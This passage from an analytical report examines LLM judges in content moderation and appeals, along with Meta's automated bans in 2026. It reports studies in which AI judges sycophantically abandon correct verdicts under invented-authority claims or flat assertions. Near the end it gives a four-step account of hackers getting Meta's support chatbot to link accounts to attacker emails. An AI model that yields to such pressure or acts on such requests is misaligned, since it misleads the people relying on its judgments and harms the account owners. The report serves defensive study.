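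False alarms make a new attack look stronger than it is, which benefits the people publishing it. Missed violations can make a chatbot look safer than it is. Earlier work such as RobustJudge indicates that unusual or optimised text can cause judges to miss violations. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't show how often judges miss them, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT cleared.

### What the proposed remedies achieve

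Correcting for precision is sensible, but it requires human labels for each combination of attack and chatbot because the judges' accuracy varied so much from one combination to another. It also doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed.

The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged answers to a request before declaring an attack successful. If 22% of flagged answers are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten is harmful. That chance is lower if the judge keeps making the same mistake about the same request.

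For their new benchmark, ReliableBench, the researchers kept the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. This raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%, although a caption gives the starting figure as 53%. Some of the gain may be luck, because they chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. A benchmark limited to harms that are easy to judge is also a poor test of subtler ones, such as propaganda.

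Adding judges helped less than one might hope. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong classification. The researchers built a second dataset, JudgeStressTest, from 971 answers that at most one judge had classified correctly, to test future judges. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% when all the other judges were wrong about an answer. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, at least when they are this similar.

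### People who want a post kept or removed

An author who wants a post to stay up can try to influence the judge through the post's content, as the writer of the scam advertisement found by Unit 42 did. People who want somebody else's post removed can't edit it, but they can report it. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* cites research from 2022 and 2023 on people who report content to get a creator silenced or banned, including targeted campaigns against sex workers and LGBTQ+ people. This is evidence that people use the tactic against platforms' moderation systems, but it doesn't show that the tactic works on LLM judges. A limited search found no measurements of organised reporting against an LLM judge.

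*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) reports a survey in which 20 respondents stressed the need to prevent abuse of reporting. They wanted platforms to check that each report came from a person and did not serve a political agenda.

False reports can cause harm even if they have no effect on how the judge reads a post:

P(removal) = P(review) × P(judge finds a violation, given review)

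A reporting campaign can raise the chance that a harmless post is reviewed without changing the chance that the judge wrongly removes it once reviewed. Suppose a judge wrongly removes 2% of the harmless posts it reviews, and a creator publishes 50 harmless posts. If the platform reviews 1% of posts that nobody has reported, the creator can expect to lose 0.01 posts. If a hostile group reports all 50 and the platform reviews them all, the expected loss rises to one post, with a 64% chance of losing at least one if the judge's errors are independent.

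Reports also determine what a platform reviews first. According to *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), Reddit's volunteer moderators work through a queue supplied by user reports and an automatic rule-based filter. A platform might be able to review 1,000 posts a day, starting with the most reported. If 200 accounts all report the same 300 harmless posts, those posts will take up to 300 of the day's reviews, while violations with only a few reports wait.

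Having a model judge every post would remove this problem, but for now large models are often too slow and expensive for that, according to Kath and colleagues. A platform could also count reports from coordinated accounts as a single report, but it would first have to detect the coordination.

### Help with writing a legal notice

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content. Under Article 16, a notice must explain why the content is illegal, give its web address, identify the sender and include a statement of good faith. Most people don't know the law well enough to write such a notice easily, but an LLM could help them.

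Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested AI assistance with 450 people in Germany. Each person saw a simulated feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, based on German cases about banned symbols, incitement to crime, incitement to hatred and illegal drug sales. One group worked alone. Another used an assistant that suggested a single legal provision with a reason, and a third used one that gave arguments for and against several provisions. The researchers designed both assistants to be right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

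| Result | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Chose a severe penalty after an overbroad suggestion | 81.5% | 91.7% |

The main finding, in the first row, is that people were much less likely to follow a wrong suggestion when they could also read the case for the alternatives. The differences in the second and fourth rows are not statistically significant. The accuracy comparisons are only between the two assistants, so they don't show that using either is better than working alone.

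The assistants did not improve the notices' written explanations. Two trained annotators rated the explanations for legal coverage, proportionality, depth and overall quality, and their ratings showed no reliable difference between any of the three groups. The abstract says that the single-suggestion assistant can make explanations worse, but the results don't support this.

It is still unclear whether AI help leads people to demand too many removals. Removing the illegal posts may well have been right, but Sekwenz and colleagues treat the severe penalties in the last row, such as removal or account suspension, as a sign of excessive enforcement. A better test would be how often people reported the harmless posts, but the researchers excluded participants who did so. These exclusions and technical problems reduced the sample from 489 to 450.

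Participants in the experiment also earned bonuses for choosing the correct legal category, which gave them a reason to be accurate. A group that wants a lawful post removed has no such reason, and it could use the same assistant to produce many plausible notices. Sekwenz and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't assess this kind of misuse. They also warn that easier reporting could increase the number of notices platforms have to process.

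## Arguing with a judge after its verdict

When a platform removes a post, the user who wrote it can usually appeal and ask the judge to reconsider. Some appellants are right, and a judge that never changed its verdict would be useless to them. But users whose posts were rightly removed can object just as firmly, so a judge that gives in easily will undo correct verdicts as well as wrong ones.

### Verdicts that survive repetition but not a challenge

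In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) measured how easily a judge changes its verdict. They took 100 prompts from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, each with two existing answers, and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini which answer was better. They then repeated the question, asked the judge in neutral terms to reconsider, or challenged the verdict. Some challenges only expressed doubt, some claimed that outside experts disagreed, and some gave reasons for preferring one of the answers.

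Without a challenge, repeating the question changed two of 200 verdicts, and asking the judge neutrally to reconsider changed none. When the challenge always favoured the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed.

That test can't distinguish persuading a judge from merely unsettling it. With only two answers to choose from, every reversal ends at the one the challenger named. In a second, counterbalanced test, the researchers therefore chose the named answer without regard to the first verdict, so about half of the challenges supported what the judge had already said. Only 19.4% of verdicts reversed. The researchers calculated the net movement towards the named answer as:

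steering = P(judge picks the named answer after a challenge) − P(judge picks it after a neutral follow-up)

The result was −0.018, which is practically zero.

Part of the gap between 49% and 19.4% arises because the lower figure includes challenges that support the verdict as well as ones that oppose it. If supportive challenges changed nothing and opposing ones still reversed 49% of verdicts, about 24% would reverse overall. All of those reversals would be towards the named answer, so steering would be about +0.24. A value near zero means that the judges abandoned the named answer about as often as they adopted it. The published averages imply that supportive challenges reversed about 21% of verdicts and opposing ones about 18%.

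Opposing challenges worked much less well in the second test than in the first, which is odd, and dilution can't explain the difference. The wording may explain some of the other reversals. A message contradicts itself when it tells the judge that experts disagree with the verdict and then names the answer the judge already chose. The judge may have responded only to the disagreement.

The lack of steering does little to protect an appeals system with only two possible outcomes. A losing party who gets the judge to change its verdict receives the other outcome, whether or not their argument was good.

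### Invented experts and uninformative confidence

Claims about experts were the most effective challenge, reversing 74% of verdicts in the first test and 31.7% in the second. False claims of authority can also sway a judge when they appear in the original text, but here they reversed verdicts that the judge had already reached and would have repeated.

Human preferences were available for 86 of the pairs. In the first test, 64% of the reversals on these pairs moved away from the answer people preferred, which Dutta and Moharir count as harmful. Agreement with people fell from 67% to 48% after the authority challenges. It fell much less in the second test, from 63.7% to 60.5% after authority challenges and not at all after the other two kinds. The first test is closer to an appeal, though, because appellants nearly always oppose the verdict.

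Close calls were easier to overturn. Challenges reversed 75% of verdicts on the 17 pairs where the two judges had initially disagreed, compared with 43% where the judges had agreed.

Both judges gave every verdict a confidence score between 70 and 100, including verdicts they soon reversed, so an operator may not be able to protect the system by reopening only the verdicts that the judge was unsure about. Confidence dropped in 81% of the reversals, but a drop is a useful warning only if it happens less often when the judge keeps its verdict.

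The judges' new explanations overlapped little with their old ones (0.23 on average). Dutta and Moharir interpret this as rationalisation after the fact. The low overlap is weak evidence for that, since an explanation of why B is better should differ from an explanation of why A is better.

The study is also small, and both judges are old models from one family. It can't show how often a current judge would reverse.

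### When a second look improves accuracy

Suppose a share a of first verdicts are right. Reconsideration overturns a share r of the right verdicts and corrects a share w of the wrong ones. Accuracy afterwards is:

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

The first term is the right verdicts that survive, and the second is the wrong verdicts that reconsideration corrects. Subtracting the original accuracy leaves a change of (1 − a)w − ar, so reconsideration helps only if:

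w / r > a / (1 − a)

If a judge's verdicts are 90% accurate, challenging all of them improves accuracy only if w, the share of wrong verdicts it reverses, is more than nine times r, the share of right verdicts it reverses. This is because there are nine right verdicts for every wrong one.

In Dutta and Moharir's first test, the judges agreed with people on 68% of labelled verdicts, overturned 45% of the right ones and corrected 54% of the wrong ones. Reconsideration would have lowered accuracy by 13 points, to about 55% (0.68 × 0.55 + 0.32 × 0.54), even though the judges were more willing to change a wrong verdict than a right one.

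By the same condition, reconsideration helps for a given r and w only if the first judge's accuracy, a, is below w / (r + w). If a judge reverses at random, r equals w, so the appeal helps only when fewer than half of the first verdicts were right. An operator who improves the first judge therefore also needs an appeal that better distinguishes wrong verdicts from right ones.

This treats both errors as equally bad. If an operator thinks wrongly removing a post is three times as bad as wrongly restoring one, w needs to be only three times r at 90% accuracy.

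### Firm assertions and full arguments

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, give values of r and w for eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, on topics from everyday common sense to medicine. For each question, they paired the model's answer with a contradicting answer from another model, which served as the rebuttal. They selected the pairs so that the first answer was right about half the time, and the rebuttal was right whenever the first answer was wrong.

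They sent the rebuttal as a user's next message, in six styles. In a seventh condition, the model saw both answers side by side, with no user arguing for either. The table gives averages over the eight models, and the values in the last column are calculated with the formula above.

| How the model met the rival answer | Right answers abandoned (r) | Wrong answers corrected (w) | Helps only if accuracy is below |
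|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% |
| Formal rebuttal, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 66% |
| Formal rebuttal, half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 60% |
| Formal rebuttal, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 60% |
| Casual remark on the point of disagreement | 38.1% | 58.8% | 61% |
| "Are you sure?" and an answer | 42.5% | 64.5% | 60% |
| Flat statement of what the answer should be | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |

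The flat statement contained no argument, yet the models adopted its answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a full chain of reasoning. Tone may not be the only cause, since only the formal messages included a request that the model take its own earlier analysis into account.

Formal rebuttals were more persuasive when they included more reasoning, whether the rebuttals were right or wrong. An appellant who has a language model write three careful paragraphs would therefore probably do better than one who writes a single line, regardless of the merits of the appeal.

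Kim and Khashabi prefer the side-by-side comparison because it has the largest difference between w and r, 24.6 points. They advise users who want to correct a model to present the disagreement as an evaluation in a new session. But that difference is the appropriate measure only for a judge that is right half the time. None of the seven methods would help a judge that was right 90% of the time, since w was always less than twice r.

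These figures probably overstate the danger for an ordinary caseload, because Kim and Khashabi used only questions on which another model disagreed, and models may abandon right answers to such questions unusually easily. Compared with a full rebuttal, side-by-side judging cut the share of right answers abandoned from 80.3% to 43.4% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 23.5% to 13.4% for GPT-4.1, but raised it from 26.8% to 35.7% for GPT-4o mini.

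### Who appeals

The formula so far assumes that everyone appeals. If a share u of wrongly treated people appeal and a share v of rightly treated people do, the condition becomes:

w / r > a / (1 − a) × v / u

Suppose a judge removes 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. On appeal, it restores 10% of the correctly removed posts and 60% of the wrongly removed ones.

| Who appeals | Posts wrongly restored | Posts rightly restored | Accuracy afterwards | w must exceed |
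|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 90 | 60 | 87.0% | 9 × r |
| 80% of the wrongly treated, 10% of the rest | 9 | 48 | 93.9% | 1.1 × r |
| 80% of the wrongly treated, nobody else | 0 | 48 | 94.8% | 0 |
| 50% of the wrongly treated, everyone else | 90 | 30 | 84.0% | 18 × r |

The same judge raises accuracy by four points in the second row but lowers it by three in the first. An appeals system therefore depends heavily on guilty users not appealing. More of them will appeal if a chatbot writes the appeal for them, or if they hear that arguing can change the judge's verdict. A spammer with hundreds of accounts could appeal every removal automatically. Résumé screening would probably resemble the first row, because almost every rejected applicant would like another chance.

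Selective appeals don't prevent a platform from learning about its errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three researchers at Meta, treat successful appeals as a minimum count of wrongful removals:

F ≥ (1 − ε)R

where F is the number of wrongful removals, R the number of removals reversed on appeal, and ε the share of those reversals that were not genuine corrections. In their example, a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals, or 4.7%, after promising an error rate of at most 3%. It has broken the promise unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were unjustified. The people who appeal needn't be typical, because wrongful removals that nobody contests only make the true total higher.

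A judge that yields to pressure weakens this inference. If 64% of its reversals were mistaken, as in the first test by Dutta and Moharir, the 47,000 reversals would prove an error rate of only 1.7%. The platform could then be keeping its promise on removals while its appeals system restored thousands of harmful posts.

### Newer models that see their own first verdict

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models. It used 15 court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the appeal judges had disagreed. Each model first decided each case from the facts alone. It then received an argument for the opposite side, written by GPT-5.1, with or without its own first verdict in the conversation. The table gives the share of decisions that changed.

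| Judge | Sees only the argument | Also sees its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, with reasoning | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 93% | 69% |

The GPT, DeepSeek and larger Qwen models defended their earlier verdicts to some extent, while the Claude models gave up a verdict more readily when they could see it was their own. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which can occur only if the model sees that the user is contradicting it. Hiding the first verdict would therefore protect an appeals system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but make one built on DeepSeek easier to sway.

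These were hard cases without an agreed answer, so a changed decision isn't necessarily an error, and the results can't be used to estimate r or w. Resistance varied greatly between models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 rarely changed their decisions in either condition.

In the main experiment, each judge heard an argument from each side instead of one user pressing for an answer, but the quality of the advocate still mattered. With the large proprietary judges, the strongest advocate model beat the weakest in 66–79% of cases, although each argued a randomly assigned side. Access to a good chatbot could therefore make a real difference to a user without a lawyer. Swapping the order of the parties also changed 11–18% of these judges' decisions.

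### A tilt towards the complainant

A judge that hears both sides may still favor one. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on 351 disputes over internet domain names, in which a trademark holder files a complaint and the domain's owner responds. Complainants had won 66.7% of the real cases, but Mistral 7B named the complainant as the stronger party in all but two. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B also favored complainants, though less heavily.

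Llama gave the most balanced results when it assessed each argument before deciding. It was right in 72% of cases, compared with 67% for always choosing the complainant, but it identified only 31% of the cases that respondents won. These figures imply that it wrongly sided with the complainant about 80 times and the respondent about 17 times.

Pawar and colleagues leave the cause for later work. The models may have learned how such disputes usually end. Owners who don't respond lose very often, but the researchers kept only cases in which the respondent had formally argued back, about a tenth of those decided in English in 2021. The tilt isn't universal, since the models did better on 104 car insurance disputes, where the best combination was right in 80% of cases and fairly balanced between the parties. In a moderation dispute, either the person who reported the post or the person appealing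 its removal could look like the complainant, so it is unclear which a judge would favour.

### Designing the reconsideration

The best-tested design sends the appeal to a fresh judge that doesn't see the first verdict, although Suttle and Lillis's results mean that operators have to test it on their own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict on 198 of 200 repetitions, so a fresh session of the same model isn't an independent opinion and will mostly repeat its mistakes on the same material. Agarwal and colleagues make a similar point about second reviews in general, which share the platform's policy, training and tools.

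The first verdict can also reach a fresh judge indirectly. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models a refund or claim request, a policy and three past cases. When the past cases were near-copies of the request, switching their recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by about 30 to 55 percentage points. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, so newer judges are affected too. The requests were close calls, as many appeals are. A platform that stores its first decision as a precedent and then retrieves similar cases could show the second judge the verdict it meant to hide.

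Kath and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, in which one model argues for removal, another argues against it and a third decides. They cite research that found better decisions on ambiguous content with this method. It at least gives the deciding model arguments other than the appellant's.

Requiring new evidence for an appeal would exclude people who merely repeat that the judge is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues treat a case with new evidence as a new decision, so a reversal doesn't show that the first verdict was wrong given the information the judge had at the time. But appellants can invent evidence to meet the requirement, and many wrongly treated users have none to add because the judge misread their post. A platform would do better to also accept appeals that identify a specific mistake.

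Checking the evidence seems to matter more than asking for it. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) reports that, in tests on e-commerce appeals, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 87.5% when the system explicitly modelled the steps needed to verify a claim. Adding past appeals to the prompt lowered accuracy, to 63.0% when used alone and 66.7% when combined with the verification steps.

Assessing each argument before naming the stronger party raised the three models' combined accuracy on insurance disputes from 67% to 80% in Pawar and colleagues' tests. But Dutta and Moharir's judges readily wrote new reasons for their reversed verdicts, so demanding an explanation after the decision is unlikely to stop a bad reversal. Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring a judge to identify a substantive error in its first evaluation before changing its verdict, but they haven't tested this.

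The case for limiting attempts is easier to make. Suppose again that each appeal overturns 10% of right verdicts and corrects 60% of wrong ones, and that attempts are independent. After three attempts, 27% of right verdicts have been overturned and 94% of wrong ones corrected, so w has fallen from six times r to about 3.5 times. After ten, it is only about 1.5 times r. The ratio falls because the first few attempts correct most of the wrong verdicts, while later attempts continue to overturn right ones.

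In their multi-step test, Dutta and Moharir challenged 59 verdicts three times in a row, first with doubt, then authority, then evidence. Of these verdicts, 10.2% differed from the original after the first challenge, 39.0% after the second and 18.6% after the third, but 46% had changed at some point. An appellant who could stop at the first favourable verdict would therefore do much better than one who had to accept the last.

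Human review is the obvious safeguard, and Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act already bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. But a reviewer who sees the model's recommendation may simply follow it, as people often followed a wrong legal suggestion in the German experiment on reporting illegal posts. It would be safer for reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation, at least in a sample of cases.

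| Design | Closest test | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh judge, first verdict hidden | Kim and Khashabi; Suttle and Lillis | Moderation appeals |
| New evidence required | Verification steps in *Reviewing the Reviewer* | The requirement itself |
| Written reasons | Argument-by-argument assessment by Pawar and colleagues | Naming an error before reversing |
| Limit on attempts | Three successive challenges by Dutta and Moharir | An actual limit |
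| Human review | None in these experiments | Whether reviewers correct the judge's bad reversals |

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment in which an LLM judge reconsidered real moderation appeals. The closest is the e-commerce test, which concerns a different kind of dispute. Platforms report the outcomes of internal complaints, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares these self-reported figures, but a count of reversals doesn't show how many were correct.

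A platform could fill much of this gap with records it already has. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that reviewers re-decide a sample of successful appeals under the original standard, without knowing the outcome. This would show how many reversals were mistaken. To estimate r and w, the reviewers would also need a sample of the appeals the judge refused, because those include the wrong verdicts it failed to correct.

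## Account bans and appeals at Meta in 2026

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began replacing human moderators with language models on a large scale in 2026. By that summer, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition about its account bans, and many of them were convinced that software was refusing their appeals. The link between the two is less clear than most press coverage implies, because Meta blames older or different software for most of the mistakes it has admitted.

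### From an announcement to half of all reviews

In March, Meta (2026) announced an AI support assistant that could reset passwords, explain why a post had come down and show the user how to appeal. It also said more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement "over the next few years". Meta would deploy each system only after it had consistently done better than the existing methods. In early tests, one system caught twice as much sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%.

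The change came much faster than that timetable suggests. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. It is unclear how many of these requests were appeals, so models may not have been deciding half of all appeals.

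heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives more of the Financial Times findings. Insiders said Meta was automating mainly to help pay for its investments in AI, with savings in the billions of dollars, which Meta denies. Some staff thought the rollout was too fast and the performance measures inadequate, which Meta also rejects. It had trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. It had reportedly used Google's Gemini, then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A new judge can make different mistakes, so accuracy measured with Gemini wouldn't necessarily carry over.

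### What Meta's error figures leave open

Meta has mainly answered its critics by citing internal tests in which its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. These gains are much smaller than the 60% improvement in the March announcement, which applied to a single type of content.

If "errors" includes both missed violations and wrongful removals, a drop in one can hide a rise in the other. Suppose human reviewers and a model each check the same 1,000 posts, 200 of which break the rules.

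| Result | Human reviewers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 140 | 154 |
| Violations missed | 60 | 46 |
| Harmless posts removed | 40 | 41 |
| Total errors | 100 | 87 |

Both of Meta's claims are true in this example, yet the model removes slightly more harmless posts than the people did. The numbers are invented, and the real split between the two kinds of error could be much better for users. Meta could show the real split by publishing the two error rates separately, for account bans as well as for posts.

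The total number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions the system makes. With a 13% lower error rate, it would still make more mistakes than before once it handled about 15% more cases, and automation makes extra cases easier to handle.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People produce hundreds of billions of items in that time, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. The figure doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, which matters more to a user who has lost a post. It also covers content rather than accounts, and describes the second half of 2025, before the March announcement.

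### Who refuses the appeals

In its March announcement, Meta promised that people would keep "a key role" in high-risk decisions such as appeals against account bans. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published the same month, describes expert staff as "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement". The second wording is stronger because if software refused the appeals and people only checked a sample, Meta could still claim that people had a key role, but not that they made the final decision.

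Users describe appeals that look very different from human review. Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas en Facebook* (2026), a Spanish translation of a New York Times report, describes the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers across Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta marked their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. A week after they appealed, Meta rejected the appeal and told them they could not request another review. After the Times raised the case, Meta admitted the ban was a mistake and restored an account.

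Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, calls the Hansons' refusal automated. It may have been, but a week is long enough for a person to look at the case. The timing suggests automation more strongly in the case of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto resident who lost her accounts in September. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that relays Canadian news reports, says Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and barred further appeals. A careful human review in that time seems unlikely, though a reviewer could have confirmed the ban with one click.

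Meta's statement and the users' reports could both be accurate. Meta may not count a request as an appeal if software rejects it before it reaches the queue for human review. Or a person may make the final decision but nearly always accept the model's recommendation. An outsider would need Meta's records to find out, because screenshots and waiting times don't show which appeals reached a person, how long that person spent on each one or how often they overruled the software.

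Daniel Roberts, a spokesman for Meta, said that its older AI moderation tools had made all five of the bans the New York Times asked about. If so, the bans are not evidence against the new language models. But his answer does not cover the decision to uphold the Hansons' ban on appeal, which Meta now accepts was wrong. If a person made that decision, human review failed to catch the error.

The petition is also weak evidence about the new models. Boston 25's *‘More than devastating’* reported nearly 56,000 signatures on January 30, almost two months before the models were announced in March. The total was just over 60,000 by July, so if both counts refer to the same petition, about nine in ten people signed before the announcement.

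Meta said it had mistakenly banned two of the five accounts the newspaper raised and had banned a third for a legitimate reason. Hackers had taken over the other two and used them to break its child safety rules. One of these belonged to Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. In her case, the software could have judged the content correctly and still punished the wrong person. Even a good judge wouldn't have helped by reviewing the same posts again, because the evidence in her favour was in the login records. Meta had warned her about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore shortly before it banned her.

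### The Oversight Board's ruling

The Oversight Board, an independent panel funded by Meta, reviews some of Meta's content decisions. On June 4, 2026, it published its first decision on a permanent account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*. Meta had banned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Board upheld the ban but warned that this was not a blanket endorsement of how Meta bans accounts.

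The case was easy for Meta to win. Meta chose it and referred it to the Board, whose rules don't allow banned users to bring such cases themselves. Internal experts had made the decision, the threats were severe, and the Board received no statement from the account holder. The ruling therefore couldn't show whether automated bans are accurate or whether software refuses appeals.

Most of the evidence about ordinary users came from the public comments. The Board received more than 750 that met its terms, many from people who said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Some said Meta had refused their appeals within moments, apparently without human oversight. The Board calls these accounts anecdotal, and people who felt unfairly treated had the most reason to write, so the comments can't establish how common the problem is. They do show that many users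 can't tell whether a person or an automated system refused their appeal.

The Board also found faults in Meta's published rules. According to one page, a user may be barred from creating content for 30 days after five strikes, but according to another, it takes ten strikes. When an Instagram account breaks the rules, Meta only blocks it from broadcasting live rather than suspending it temporarily. Meta had done this to the banned account ten times. Many users never broadcast live, so the first penalty that affects them could be a permanent ban. This makes appeals against mistaken bans more important than they would be in a system with milder penalties.

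Four of the Board's principles bear directly on automated appeals:

- Platforms should tell users which rule they broke and what penalty they received.
- They should disclose the role of automation in the review and the penalty.
- Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and banned users should still be able to see the reasons for the ban.
- Platforms should not send an appeal through the same automated process with the same information, and should prioritise human review in edge cases.

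The last principle fits the experiments that asked a judge the same question twice and nearly always got the same verdict. Written reasons give a second review something new to consider, but they also give a guilty user a chance to persuade the judge. The Board doesn't discuss that risk. Because it wants AI reviews to take written submissions into account, it is important to test how easily those submissions can change the reviewing model's verdict.

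Relying on human review for "edge cases" also leaves a gap, because software that falsely accuses someone of child exploitation may not flag the case as one. Language models used as judges can report high confidence in verdicts they would soon reverse, so a platform that lets the model select which appeals a person reviews could miss the mistakes the model can't detect.

### Meta's response and the next case

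The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, though press reports described its principles as recommendations. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes Meta as welcoming the decision and promising an update after a review. WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook* reported that Meta had 60 days to respond. A limited search found no formal response since then, though Meta may have published one.

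The same report describes two women in Maryland whom Meta had banned over alleged child exploitation. One of them says Meta refused to explain further, citing privacy and security. Users can't write a useful appeal without knowing which picture or message led to the accusation. Both women got their accounts back after the television station contacted Meta.

On December 2, 2026, the Oversight Board announced another case in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*. Meta had permanently banned an Instagram account in February because its profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement, and its name contained a racial slur. The Board says it expects to make formal recommendations in future account cases, so this case could have more practical effect than the pilot.

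But this case won't test an automated ban either, because a human reviewer decided that the picture broke the rules after two users reported the account. Meta itself again referred the case to the Board, and the user never appealed, so the Board has no refused appeal to examine in either case.

### A support assistant that could change an email address

The best-documented failure of Meta's AI in 2026 was not a moderation verdict or an appeal. It happened in account recovery, the process for people who can't log in. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method, which hackers demonstrated in a video on Telegram:

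1. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to appear to be near the account owner's home town.
2. The attacker asked for a password reset and chose to chat with the AI support assistant.
3. The attacker asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address.
4. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used it to set a new password.

Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that 20,225 accounts were hijacked, based on Meta's filing with the state of Maine. The attacks began around April 17, and Meta discovered the flaw on May 31. According to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, Meta considers the number an upper limit because some of the requests may have come from the real owners. A later New York Times report, summarised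 in Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*, said the flaw had affected about 34,000 accounts and that roughly 20,000 of them were compromised, which is compatible with Meta's figure.

Meta says the assistant worked as intended and that a bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account. The company disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links and made the affected users reset their passwords. It also promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. A spokesman said the problem was fixed, but users reported more takeovers the next day, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

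If Meta is right, a plain request to the chatbot was enough for the hackers, though much of the press coverage says they tricked it. The attack reportedly failed on accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. That supports Meta's emphasis on checks outside the model, but it doesn't clear Meta of responsibility for giving the assistant access to a system that lacked such checks.

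David C's advice on prompt injection is that a model processing a stranger's text should have no more power than the stranger. The assistant had more, because it could start a password reset for any account without proof that the person chatting with it was the owner. A stricter prompt would have been a poor fix, since a persuasive user might get round it. It would be safer for ordinary code to block reset links to unknown addresses, regardless of the model's output.

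### What a refusal saves

A platform saves money when it refuses appeals quickly and makes the refusal final. Suppose a careful human review costs $4 and one appeal in 20 deserves to succeed. The platform then spends $80 for every wrongly banned user it finds. It recovers that money only if the restored account brings in at least $80 in advertising revenue, and the account may be worth far more to its owner than to the platform. Cheryl Gilson, who runs a small printing business in Massachusetts, told Boston 25 that losing her accounts cost her several thousand dollars in a year.

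Refusing appeals also makes a platform look more accurate to anyone who measures its mistakes by counting successful appeals, as Agarwal and colleagues do. If a platform wrongly bans 1,000 users, all of them appeal, and it restores 600 accounts, the count is 600 mistakes. If it restores only 50, the count falls to 50, although 950 people are still wrongly banned instead of 400. A manager who has to reduce the number of reversed decisions could do so by making appeals harder to win.

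This doesn't prove that Meta designs its appeals to fail. Meta loses advertising when it bans an honest business, and wrongful bans bring bad publicity. It also has good reason to be strict, because restoring the account of someone who exploits children could do terrible harm. But a user whose appeal is refused can't easily move 20 years of contacts to a competitor, so Meta loses less from a bad appeals process than a shop would from bad customer service.

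People with influence seem to get a proper review more easily. The New York Times and WMAR-2 News both got accounts restored by asking about them. The journalist in the Oversight Board's case had to complain through contacts at Meta before anyone removed the threats against her. Some of the Board's commenters had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff, but said they still couldn't get meaningful help.

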